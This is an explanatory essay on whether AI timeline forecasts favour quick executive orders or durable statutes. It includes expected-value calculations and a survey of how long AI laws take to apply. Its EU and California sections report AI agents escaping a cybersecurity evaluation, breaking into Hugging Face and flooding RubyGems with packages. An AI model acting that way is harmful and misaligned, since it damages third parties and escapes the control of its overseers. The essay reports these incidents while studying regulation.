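# How AI timelines change the value of durable and quick policy wins

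## What are quick and durable policy wins, and why does AI's timing matter?

Governments can set rules for AI developers quickly, mostly by executive action, or slowly, by passing laws. A later government can usually undo the quick kind more easily. For example, on October 30, 2023, United States President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required the developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the federal government. President Donald Trump revoked it a little under fifteen months later, on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term.

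The order's value depends on when AI becomes capable enough for such a rule to matter. If that had happened in 2024, the order would have been in force, while a bill introduced the same autumn as the order would probably still have been in committee. If it happens in 2026, the order is gone and contributes nothing apart from anything it left behind, such as trained staff. A law begun in October 2023 might or might not be ready by then. If it happens in 2035, the order is worth no more than in 2026, but the law looks much better, because twelve years is long enough to pass and implement one, though also long enough for Congress to repeal it.

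A *quick win* is a policy that can be operating within about a year, usually through executive action or a voluntary agreement. A *durable win* is a policy that is hard to repeal, usually a statute. The *critical period* is the months or years in which AI systems become capable enough that rules on their developers could matter most. People who worry about this period tend to tie it to the automation of AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz gives the usual reason in his November 2026 blog post *Quickly, There's No Time*: a system that can take over AI research can help build its own successors, so systems should soon become much stronger.

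### Who makes a rule and who can undo it

| Instrument | Who makes it | Who can undo it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive order | The president, under the Constitution or a power delegated by Congress | Any later president, by signing another order; Congress; the courts |
| Agency rule | A federal agency acting under a statute, usually after publishing a draft and taking public comment | The agency, by the same procedure; Congress; the courts |
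| Federal statute | Both houses of Congress and the president, or two-thirds of each house over a veto | A later Congress, by the same route; the courts, if it breaches the Constitution |
| State law | A state's legislature and governor, or in some states the voters | The same state; the courts; Congress, by preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law) |
| EU regulation | The European Parliament and the Council of member governments, on a proposal from the European Commission | The same bodies, by the same route; the EU's Court of Justice |
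| Voluntary accord | The companies that sign it, often together with a government | Any signatory, by ceasing to comply |

A president can issue an executive order quickly because it needs nobody else's vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024), a briefing by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, notes that a valid order has the force of law until a president, Congress or a court voids it, and that the duty to publish it does not delay its effect. The next president can reverse it just as quickly. In April 1992, George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell their employees that the law did not oblige them to join a union. The next three presidents each reversed their predecessor's policy within weeks of taking office: Bill Clinton in February 1993, George W. Bush in February 2001 and Barack Obama in January 2009.

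Executive orders also cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated or rewrite a statute. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that the order imposes no duties on private parties, carries no penalty and does not change the legal definition of AI, which only Congress can do. A president who wants to bind AI companies by order therefore needs an existing power that allows it.

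A statute is both slow to pass and durable because passing or repealing it requires the agreement of both houses and the president, or of a very large majority in Congress.

Voluntary accords are at the other end of the range. On the day of the renaming order, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes one page of commitments to internal controls on models, an internal team to check them, and outside audits and evaluations. The accord took little time and no legislation, and a signatory can withdraw from it. It could still have some lasting effect, because Arnold & Porter expect that such commitments can over time shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

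### Winning, lag and survival

Whether a rule is operating when it is needed depends on the chance of winning it, its *lag*, and its *survival*. Lag is the time from the start of a campaign for the rule until the rule binds anyone in practice. Survival is the probability that a rule, once operating, is still operating at a given later date. A rule that does badly on any one of these will probably be absent in the critical period, even if it does well on the other two.

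Lag can continue after a policy is signed. In his first week in office, Obama signed an order that his administration presented as the first step in closing the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay. The facility was still open when the Congressional Research Service wrote about it in July 2024, so the order's lag was, in effect, unlimited. Statutes have a milder version of this problem, since legislators often set the first compliance date a year or more after passage.

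A policy's chance of still being in force depends on the date you ask about. An executive order signed early in a presidency may have a good chance of lasting until the next inauguration but a poor chance of lasting a month longer. An average lifetime for executive orders would hide that difference, which a campaigner needs to know.

### What a timeline forecast is

An *AI timeline* is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches some stated capability. People often quote only the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will have reached that capability.

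A median date leaves out probabilities that matter when choosing between quick and durable policies, as Brendan Halstead's forecast shows. Halstead works with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In August 2026, the group's model gave a 70% chance that AI would automate coding by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and, in the group's update that month, lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. His median therefore falls before 2030, and "coding automation before 2030" would be a fair headline, but he also left a 40% chance that it comes after January 2030 or never, and a 20% chance that it comes after January 2035 or never. Someone choosing between an executive order that may not outlast the inauguration of January 2029 and a statute that may not take effect before then needs to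 know how likely automation is before and after that date, which the median doesn't show.

In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's forecasters objected to press articles, including one in the Guardian, that implied they had been confident of a milestone in 2027. They wrote that they could not confidently predict any specific year. According to the same post, the median forecast of one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 at the end of 2022. Some of these figures are reconstructed from differently worded statements, so the exact years are unreliable. But the shifts are large, and a campaign for a law takes years, so its organisers should expect the forecasts to change before it ends.

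### The forecasts as they stand

The AI Futures Project's main milestone through most of 2026 was the *automated coder*, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's by a similar amount. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that their timelines had shortened only slightly.

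Their timelines then shortened sharply. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI, a more demanding milestone than the automated coder. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

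The largest single cause was a report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR had spent eleven weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

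Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its main conclusions about risk. The notice adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The November forecasts may well be right, but they rely heavily on one report about one company.

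Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If nobody slows development down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the short forecasts rest on benchmarks, and that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than those forecasts imply, with the gap growing. His data include little or nothing from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures. Naam and METR could therefore both be right about the companies they looked at, and much depends on whether the other companies are about to follow Anthropic.

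Forecasts differ partly because they cover different milestones, such as automating coding, AI research or all white-collar work. Someone could consistently expect AI to take over AI research in 2028 but need many more years to outperform strong professionals in every office job. Forecasters also disagree about the same milestone. Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027, while Mowshowitz thinks it is slightly less likely than not.

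None of these events is the critical period. Mowshowitz separates the date of a capability from the date of its physical effects, and both from the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. The point of no return is the real deadline for a rule, and capability forecasts give only a rough estimate of it. The AI Futures forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so a rule that slowed it would push back the date its supporters were planning around.

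### The dispute

On one view, durability is wasted if the critical period falls within the current presidential term. A statute's advantage over an executive order comes mostly after a change of government, when the need for it would have passed. Meanwhile, there would have been no rule during the years it took to get the statute through Congress. This argument is most persuasive to people with short timelines, who place most of their probability within about five years.

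Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised a similar worry in March 2025 in *Import AI 405*, an issue of his newsletter. He wrote that powerful AI would probably arrive during the current administration. He had been recommending "no regret" measures, which help on any timeline, such as building up independent testing of AI systems. He thought these would almost certainly fall short if powerful systems came in late 2026 or 2027. Clark argues for stronger action sooner, without favouring any particular instrument. One of his examples, compulsory testing of models before release, could be imposed by statute.

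The opposing view is that a revocable rule fails just when people want it most. During the critical period, a rule on AI developers would cost them more than ever before. A company close to a breakthrough would want it gone, and so might a government that feared a foreign rival. If one signature can lift the rule, somebody will press for it. The important property here is *resistance to pressure*, meaning how likely a rule is to hold when a government or company badly wants it lifted. The number of years a rule has lasted is a poor guide to this, because an order might stand untouched for three years and then be lifted in the first week it stopped a company from doing something valuable.

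The Biden order is weak evidence for this second view, since it ended because of a change of president, not a crisis. The events of 2026 are slightly more relevant because they all took place under one president. In June, apparently in reaction to the cybersecurity risks of new models, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. By the end of September, with concern about safety still rising, he was endorsing corporate "self-policing", which Crowell & Moring read as a move in the opposite direction.

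A quick rule can also provoke a backlash that undoes it. Clark expected that this could happen if a short timeline led to very strict security at AI companies and the danger then took longer to appear, with companies finding the measures onerous and dropping them. Supporters of quick action can fairly reply that statutes are vulnerable too, since Congress can amend them under the same pressure and agencies can decline to enforce them. How much harder a statute is to lift in an emergency, and how many years it takes to get one working, are empirical questions.

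## How can one value a rule that may be gone when it is needed?

Choosing between an executive order and a statute means combining several chances, which is hard to do by feel. A yearly repeal risk of only 3% adds up to about 30% over twelve years. A statute with only a 25% chance of passing may still be the better bet if the executive order will probably be gone by the time it is needed. Multiplying the chances gives a rough value for each rule and shows which chance is most worth improving.

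### The formula

Suppose everyone knew the date, t, on which AI would become capable enough for a rule to matter. The chance that the rule is in force on that date, called its *presence*, combines the chance of winning it, its lag and its survival:

presence(t) = w × s(t) × r(t)

Here w is the chance of winning the rule, s(t) is the chance that the rule, once won, has started by t, and r(t) is the chance that it then survives until t. A long lag between winning the rule and its start makes s(t) zero for early dates.

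A rule's value depends on how much good it does as well as on whether it is still in place. Let e(t) be the good the rule does if it is operating at time t, and b(t) the good that other measures would have done at t without it. If the rule is operating at t, it adds e(t) − b(t). For example, a federal order requiring companies to report their safety tests would add little if state law would already have required the same reports. Over time, b(t) probably rises, since supporters of a failed bill can try again and other governments may act.

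Nobody knows the date, so the last step is to weight each possible date by its probability, p(t), and add up the results:

V = Σ p(t) × w × s(t) × r(t) × [e(t) − b(t)]

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from Forethought, similarly separates the probability of each timeline from what it calls leverage, the good one can do if that timeline turns out to be true.

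The formula makes the strong simplifying assumption that a rule counts only if it is in force on the day AI arrives. An order that a president revokes the day before scores the same as one that nobody signed, even if it left behind trained staff or testing methods that companies kept using.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. It is December 2026, and a group can campaign for either an executive order or a statute.

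- The order has a 60% chance of being won and would operate within months. It faces a 50% chance of revocation in January 2029 and again every four years after that.
- The statute has a 25% chance of being won. It would start in three years, in December 2029, and then face a 3% risk of repeal each year.

AI arrives in mid-2028, at the end of 2031 or at the end of 2041.

Assuming that a rule is at risk of revocation only at inaugurations is crude, but it has some basis. The Congressional Research Service notes that people have judged presidents by their first hundred days since at least Franklin Roosevelt's time. This pressures new administrations to act quickly on campaign promises, and executive orders are a convenient way to do so.

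No inauguration falls before mid-2028, so the chance that the order is in force then equals its chance of being won, 0.60. By the end of 2031 it must survive one inauguration, which halves the chance to 0.30. By the end of 2041 it must survive four, in 2029, 2033, 2037 and 2041, which leaves 0.60 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.04.

The statute will not have taken effect by mid-2028, so its presence then is zero. By the end of 2031 it will have been exposed to repeal for two years, so its presence is 0.25 × 0.97², or about 0.24. By the end of 2041 it will have been exposed for twelve years, and its presence falls to about 0.17.

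| Arrival of AI | Order's presence | Statute's presence | Short-timeline weight | Long-timeline weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2028 | 0.60 | 0 | 50% | 10% |
| End of 2031 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 30% | 30% |
| End of 2041 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 20% | 60% |
| **Score, short weights** | **0.40** | **0.11** | | |
| **Score, long weights** | **0.17** | **0.17** | | |

We first assume that both rules do the same amount of good while operating, that this amount is the same at every date, and that without them, no other rule would have been in force. Each rule's score is then the probability that it is in force when AI arrives. With the short-timeline weights, the order scores about 0.40 and the statute about 0.11. With the long-timeline weights, they tie at about 0.17.

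Neither set of weights is anyone's forecast. The short-timeline weights assume slow progress by the standards of November 2026, because Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, before the earliest date in the example.

The long weights have their median at the end of 2041, close to a figure from a survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, the 1,580 respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. This is weak support for the long weights, because the respondents answered in December 2024 and doing every task is a much more demanding milestone than automating AI research. The date also depended heavily on the survey's wording, moving to 2098 when the question was about automating every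 occupation.

Recent experience favours shorter timelines. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while leaders of AI companies overestimated it slightly. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress, but we can't infer from eighteen months of errors how many years remain.

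### The break-even multiple

A statute and an order would rarely be equally effective. The *break-even multiple* is how many times more effective the durable rule must be, while operating, to equal the quick one in expected value. With the short weights it is 0.40 divided by 0.11, or about 3.8 when calculated from the unrounded figures. With the long weights it is about 1.

The multiple rises steeply as the early date becomes more likely. In the following figures, the end of 2031 always has a 30% probability, and the split of the remaining 70% between the other two dates varies.

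| Chance that AI arrives in mid-2028 | Break-even multiple |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.0 |
| 30% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 3.8 |
| 70% | 7.2 |

If mid-2028 were certain, no multiple would be high enough, because the statute would not have started.

So if the two rules are equally effective, the order is worth more once the chance of arrival in mid-2028 exceeds about 10%. Most people who take the forecasts of late 2026 seriously would put the chance of arrival by then higher than that. For them, the main question is how much more effective the statute would be.

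A multiple of 3.8 is high but quite possible. A statute can create new duties, pay for inspectors and set fines, while an order has to rely on existing powers. If the order only invites companies to cooperate, the statute could easily be four times as effective. But an order that used a strong existing power to demand the same test reports as the statute might be nearly as good while it lasted. The multiple would then be close to 1, and the order would be clearly better on short timelines.

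### Is it better to start sooner or to last longer?

A bill's supporters often have to trade one feature for another. They can use the formula to calculate how much each trade would raise or lower the statute's score.

| Change to the statute | Score, short weights | Score, long weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.105 | 0.175 |
| Lag cut from three years to one | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Repeal risk removed | 0.125 | 0.225 |
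| Both of these | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance of winning doubled to 50% | 0.21 | 0.35 |

With short weights, cutting the lag to one year roughly doubles the statute's score, from 0.105 to 0.22, because the statute would then start in December 2027, in time for mid-2028, the date that carries half the probability. Removing the repeal risk raises the score much less. The statute would still start too late for mid-2028, and two years of repeal risk only slightly reduce its chance of being in force at the end of 2031.

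With long weights, the order of importance reverses. Most of the probability is now at the end of 2041, and by then twelve years of small risks have lowered the chance that the statute is still in force by almost a third. Removing those risks raises the score to 0.225, while cutting the lag raises it to 0.19. The two changes are equally valuable when the chance of arrival in mid-2028 is about 21% and the chance of arrival at the end of 2031 is again held at 30%.

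Even a statute with both improvements scores only 0.25 with short weights, well below the order's 0.40. A statute can't score more than its chance of being won. That chance multiplies the statute's presence at every date, so doubling it doubles the score on any timeline. With short weights, doubling the chance raises the score about as much as cutting the lag to one year. With long weights, it raises the score more than removing the lag and repeal problems together.

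This matters when a concession would win votes. With short weights, insisting on a one-year lag is worthwhile even if it cuts the chance of winning from 25% to 12%. With long weights, it is worthwhile only if the chance stays above about 23%. By contrast, short weights make it easier to accept a *sunset clause*, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Suppose the clause ended the statute after ten years, in December 2039, with no renewal. Supporters should accept it if it raised the chance of winning from 25% to more than about 37% with short weights, or more than about 62% with long weights.

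In this example, a shorter lag helps only if it lets the statute start before another of the three possible arrival dates. Cutting the lag from three years to two gains nothing, because the statute would still start too late for an arrival in mid-2028. A real forecast spreads its probability over many months, so starting a month earlier is worth roughly the chance that AI arrives in the added month, multiplied by the chance of winning the statute.

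For the same reason, cutting the lag stops helping if AI arrives soon enough. If it arrived in mid-2027, a rule with a one-year lag would be as useless as one with a three-year lag. A statute begun in December 2026 with a one-year lag would start at the end of 2027, the year in which Lifland and colleagues expect the superhuman AI researcher. Someone who shares their forecast should put less effort into shortening a bill's compliance period and more into rules that can start within weeks.

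### What the example leaves out

**The critical period lasts for some time.** The example treats arrival as a single day. Suppose the critical period instead lasts two years from each arrival date, and a rule's value depends on the share of that time it is in effect. If the period begins in mid-2028, the January 2029 inauguration comes less than seven months into it, and the order's average presence falls from 0.60 to 0.38. The statute is now in effect for about the last six months, which raises its average from zero to 0.07.

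With short weights, this alone reduces the break-even multiple from 3.8 to about 2. With long weights, the statute moves ahead, 0.18 to 0.13. A longer critical period therefore favours the statute, provided the statute is still useful when it is in force for only the later part of that period. If the decisive events came in the first few months, the original figures would be more accurate.

The length of the critical period probably also depends on when it begins. Forethought expects progress after the automation of AI research to be slower if that automation comes later. One reason is that AI can speed up software improvements before it can speed up chip design and production, so an early acceleration would come mainly from software, which improves fastest. Another is that if each improvement is harder to make, AI arrives later and accelerates more slowly. A slower acceleration would give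 governments more time to make new rules after the critical period had begun. That would make it less valuable to have a rule ready beforehand, particularly a statute whose benefits come mostly at late dates.

**A campaign's strength affects both winning and survival.** The example treats the statute's 25% chance of being won and its 3% yearly repeal risk as separate facts, but Foster (2024), in *Persistent unilateral action*, gives a reason to doubt that they are. In his mathematical model, interest groups pressure Congress and the president. A group too weak to get a statute settles for action by the president alone, then loses it when a hostile president takes office because the group is still weak. A strong group gets a statute and later uses the same strength to defend it. The model would produce fragile orders and durable statutes even if both were equally easy to reverse in law. Foster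 accepts that statutes may also be harder to reverse for legal reasons, but his argument implies that comparing past orders with past statutes can exaggerate how much the legal form protects a rule.

A campaign with a 25% chance of success is probably not very strong. If it wins because an accident dominates the news for a month, it may have few allies when opponents later try to amend the statute. A repeal risk of 3% would then be too low, and raising it would lower the statute's score, mainly with long weights.

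An order can also create its own supporters. Under Obama, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to spend resources enforcing federal cannabis law in states that had legalised the drug. Jeff Sessions, Trump's first attorney general and an opponent of legalisation, withdrew that guidance in January 2018. Foster finds that the department had not evidently resumed enforcement by January 2020, and attributes this to the growing strength of the groups that had benefited from the policy. An order that required outside testing of AI models might likewise create a group of testing companies that support it, though they would probably be much weaker than the companies that wanted it lifted.

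**An order that survives one inauguration is more likely to survive the next.** The example treats each inauguration as an independent coin toss. Suppose instead that every later president would keep the same half of all orders, and that the next president revokes the rest. An order still has a 50% chance of surviving January 2029, but if it does, it is then safe. The probability that it is in force at the end of 2041 rises from 0.04 to 0.30, and its score with long weights nearly doubles, from 0.17 to 0.33, while the statute's stays at 0.17. The tie on long timelines is therefore much less reliable than the order's lead on short ones, because this change breaks the tie but increases the lead.

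Revoked orders are sometimes reissued. Foster describes how Republican presidents have repeatedly reissued the "Mexico City policy", which denies federal money to foreign organisations that provide or promote abortion, after Democrats rescinded it. An AI order that followed this pattern would be in force on many dates far in the future. But a president who reissues a policy on party principle might well have introduced it without the original campaign, which would then deserve little of the credit.

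LegBranch's *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"* reports that the risk of repeal for landmark federal laws rises for about ten years and then steadily falls. This pattern makes little difference to the example, because even with no repeal risk in its first two years, the statute's presence at the end of 2031 would rise only from 0.235 to 0.25.

Counting only formal repeals is a more serious error. Ragusa argues in *Undoing Past Policies* that repeals are unusually hard to pass, partly because they leave legislators little room to bargain over the result. But he warns that Congress can achieve much the same by amending a law, cutting its funding or failing to reauthorise it. After the 2016 election, Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, but they cut its penalty for being uninsured to zero. An AI statute whose fines Congress had set to zero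 would remain law but do very little. The survival figure should therefore be the chance that the statute's key provisions remain effective, which is lower than the chance that it escapes repeal.

Ragusa also finds that repeals are most likely when a united party has just returned to power after a long absence. Such an election would often bring a hostile president too, so the order could be revoked and the statute repealed at around the same time. This doesn't change either rule's individual score, but winning both provides less insurance than it would if their risks were independent.

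**The arrival date of powerful AI and the politics of regulating it affect each other.** If AI becomes powerful quickly, voters and politicians may become alarmed sooner, which would make both rules easier to win on the timelines where they are needed early. The order would benefit more, because a statute passed in a panic could still take effect too late. Rapid progress would also give companies and governments stronger reasons to lift a rule, which would make whichever rule was easier to lift less valuable.

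A rule that slowed development would change the arrival date too. Suppose an order delayed AI's arrival by eighteen months from mid-2028. AI would then arrive after the January 2029 inauguration, when the order might be gone, but also after December 2029, when the statute could be operating. Such an order is worth more if somebody has already begun work on the law that would replace it.

**The same rule may do more good at one date than at another.** In a rough test of this in Forethought's note, two contributors each estimated how good the future would be if humanity avoided an AI takeover and AI research was automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045. Both gave 2035 the highest value, 29% above 2027 in one case and 54% in the other. Forethought stresses that a slightly different model could easily have changed the ranking. Applying their figures to the three arrival dates in the example makes only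 a small difference to the break-even multiple, which falls from 3.8 to between 3.1 and 3.7 with short weights and rises from about 1.0 to between 1.0 and 1.2 with long weights.

Other measures could matter more. Suppose that, starting at the end of 2041, other rules would have supplied half of the benefit anyway. With long weights, the order would then score about 0.16 and the statute 0.12, instead of tying. For people with long timelines, the value of a statute therefore depends partly on whether it would eventually pass without them.

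**Campaigns take money and effort.** The formula leaves these out. *Normative Implications of Political Decision-Making for Benefit-Cost Analysis* argues that appraisers should check whether a project's expected value covers its political costs, which are wasted if the proposal fails. The statute campaign in the example fails three times out of four. If it also costs five times as much as the campaign for the order, and the money saved by choosing the order would do as much good elsewhere, the statute has to clear a bar five times higher to be worth choosing. The break-even multiple rises from 3.8 to about 19 with short weights, and from 1 to about 5 with long ones.

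## How long do AI rules take to start working?

The statute in the worked example had a lag of three years. For real AI rules, the lag has ranged from three months for part of Biden's 2023 executive order to more than seven years for the last duties in the EU AI Act.

How long a rule takes to start working depends largely on which dates one counts between. *Proposal* is the date somebody publishes a draft. *Adoption* is the date the text becomes final. *Legal application* is the date its duties begin to bind. *First real use* is the date something happens because of the rule, such as a company filing a report, an auditor completing an audit, or a regulator enforcing a request. For several of these rules, most of the wait comes after adoption, though news coverage tends to treat adoption as the end of the process.

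| Rule | Proposed | Adopted | Applies from | First real use | Months to application |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biden order: reports of safety tests | No public draft | Oct 2023 | Jan 2024 | Early 2024 | 3 |
| US agency rule to make those reports regular | Sept 2024 | Never | Never | Never | – |
| California SB 53 | Jan 2025 | Sept 2025 | Jan 2026 | Dec 2025 | 12 |
| New York RAISE Act | Mar 2025 | Dec 2025 | Jan 2027 | None yet | 22 |
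| Illinois SB 315: audits | – | July 2026 | 2028 | None yet | 17 or more |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose model duties | Apr 2021 | May 2024 | Aug 2025 | By mid-2026 | 51 |
| EU AI Act: Commission's powers over those models | Apr 2021 | May 2024 | Aug 2026 | Aug 2026 | 63 |
| EU AI Act: stand-alone high-risk systems | Apr 2021 | May 2024 | Dec 2027 | None yet | 79 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems inside products | Apr 2021 | May 2024 | Aug 2028 | None yet | 87 |
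| USA PATRIOT Act | Sept 2001 | Oct 2001 | Oct 2001 | Oct 2001 | 1 |

The months run from proposal to legal application, except for the Biden order and SB 315, where they run from signature.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2021/0106/COD COM (2021) 206*, the official record of the Act's passage, shows that the European Parliament adopted amendments in June 2023 and held its final vote in March 2024, and that the Council approved the Act on May 21, 2024, 37 months after the proposal. The Act entered into force that August, but none of its main duties applied yet. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows them taking effect over the next four years, starting with bans on certain uses of AI in February 2025.

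The duties that matter most to leading AI companies cover general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. They weren't in the 2021 proposal. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026), from the legal research group LawAI, explains that lawmakers added them after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The duties applied about 32 months after that release, compared with 51 months after the proposal. Adding them to a bill that was already 19 months old probably saved a good deal of time.

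For the first year, companies had duties but the Commission had no power to enforce them. Most of the relevant companies still signed a code of practice, and the Commission's AI Office received information from them and held talks about how they assessed risk, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). The Commission's powers began on August 2, 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that they went to more than 30 companies.

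In July, OpenAI's models escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, but LawAI doubts that the EU AI Act clearly required it to. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers death, serious harm to health or property, and similar outcomes, and may exclude a cyberattack that causes no physical damage. The Commission interprets the duty to report more broadly, but its interpretation doesn't bind the courts. It is also unclear how far the Act applies to models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages.

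Lawyers were still disputing the Act's reach in October (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Until then it had only asked questions. Staffing could slow enforcement further. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a finding that the Office's planned staff and budget look inadequate. These duties are in effect, but after an incident, a decision from the regulator may take months of correspondence.

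Even a published start date is unreliable. The rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or built into medical devices, were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but lawmakers postponed them that June. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the Council, gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The Commission had originally proposed making the delay depend on whether technical standards were ready. Rules that rely on unfinished standards are likely to be postponed.

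### State laws on frontier AI

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws (California's, New York's and Illinois's) on the most powerful AI models. All three rely on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports, but their timetables differ by years.

California's SB 53 was the fastest. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on January 7, 2025, and it became law on September 29, according to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). It took effect on January 1, 2026. Its duties on the largest AI companies moved even faster. Wiener announced them only on July 9, less than six months before they applied, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Anthropic published its framework under the law in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect.

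But the campaign was older than the bill. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* traces it to February 2024, when Wiener introduced SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Counting from then, the lag was almost 23 months. That is the fairer figure for a campaigner starting from nothing, though six months is possible once legislators have spent a year arguing about the subject.

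SB 53 was quick partly because it required less than SB 1047, which would have mandated outside audits, a means of shutting models down and clearer liability for harm. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as a compromise that required transparency instead of giving the state control, and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened it further after industry lobbying. The drawback became clear in the summer of 2026, when Hugging Face was attacked. The law had been in force for half a year, but it may well have required no report of the attack. LawAI points out that three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require physical harm to have already happened, so they will often not cover an AI agent that escapes its test environment and attacks another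 company.

New York's RAISE Act covers similar issues. Legislators introduced it in March 2025, two months after SB 53, and passed it that June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, exactly a year after SB 53. Most of the delay came after the legislature passed the bill, with six months until the governor signed it and another twelve for the compliance period. In California, the equivalent steps took less than four months.

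Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires audits starting in 2028, which the California law does not. A company can write its own safety framework in a few weeks, but few people have the training or independence to audit a frontier model. The longer wait is probably reasonable, though it means the most demanding duty in the three laws starts after the date when AI would take over AI research under the shortest forecasts. Start dates can also move. In 2025, Newsom signed a bill that delayed another law, the California AI Transparency Act, which had been due to take effect in January 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, 2025).

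### Executive action has a lag too

Biden's order of October 30, 2023 gave federal agencies deadlines, mostly 90 to 270 days away. The most important 90-day task was for the Commerce Department to start requiring the reports on safety tests. In late January 2024 the White House announced that agencies had completed all the 90-day actions, and that the government had used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel these reports. It made similar announcements in April and July for the 180-day and 270-day actions.

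This is the administration's own account, and many of the tasks were to publish guidance or write a report, which is easier than making a company do something. Still, three months from signature to a binding demand is shorter than the wait for any of the AI statutes in the table.

Making the demand permanent and enforceable took longer. In September 2024, more than ten months after the order, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

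On September 18, 2026, after the summer's incidents, California Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger AI laws by November 16. They published their recommendations two days late, on November 18. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists independent testing throughout a model's development, a state power to order an emergency shutdown, and a power to limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Nearly all of this would need new legislation, so the two months spent producing the plan are only the start of the lag. Newsom also told agencies to speed up the implementation of two statutes he had recently signed, one on organisations that verify AI systems and one creating a register of AI auditors. Such an order can be valuable even if it creates no duties itself, because it shortens the time before a more durable law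 takes effect.

### How long do federal agencies take?

Many federal statutes leave the details to an agency, which adds a second delay. In *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 16 rules. They took about four years on average, ranging from roughly one year to nearly fourteen. GAO warned that its sample did not represent all agencies or rules, and that agencies kept few records of how long their work took.

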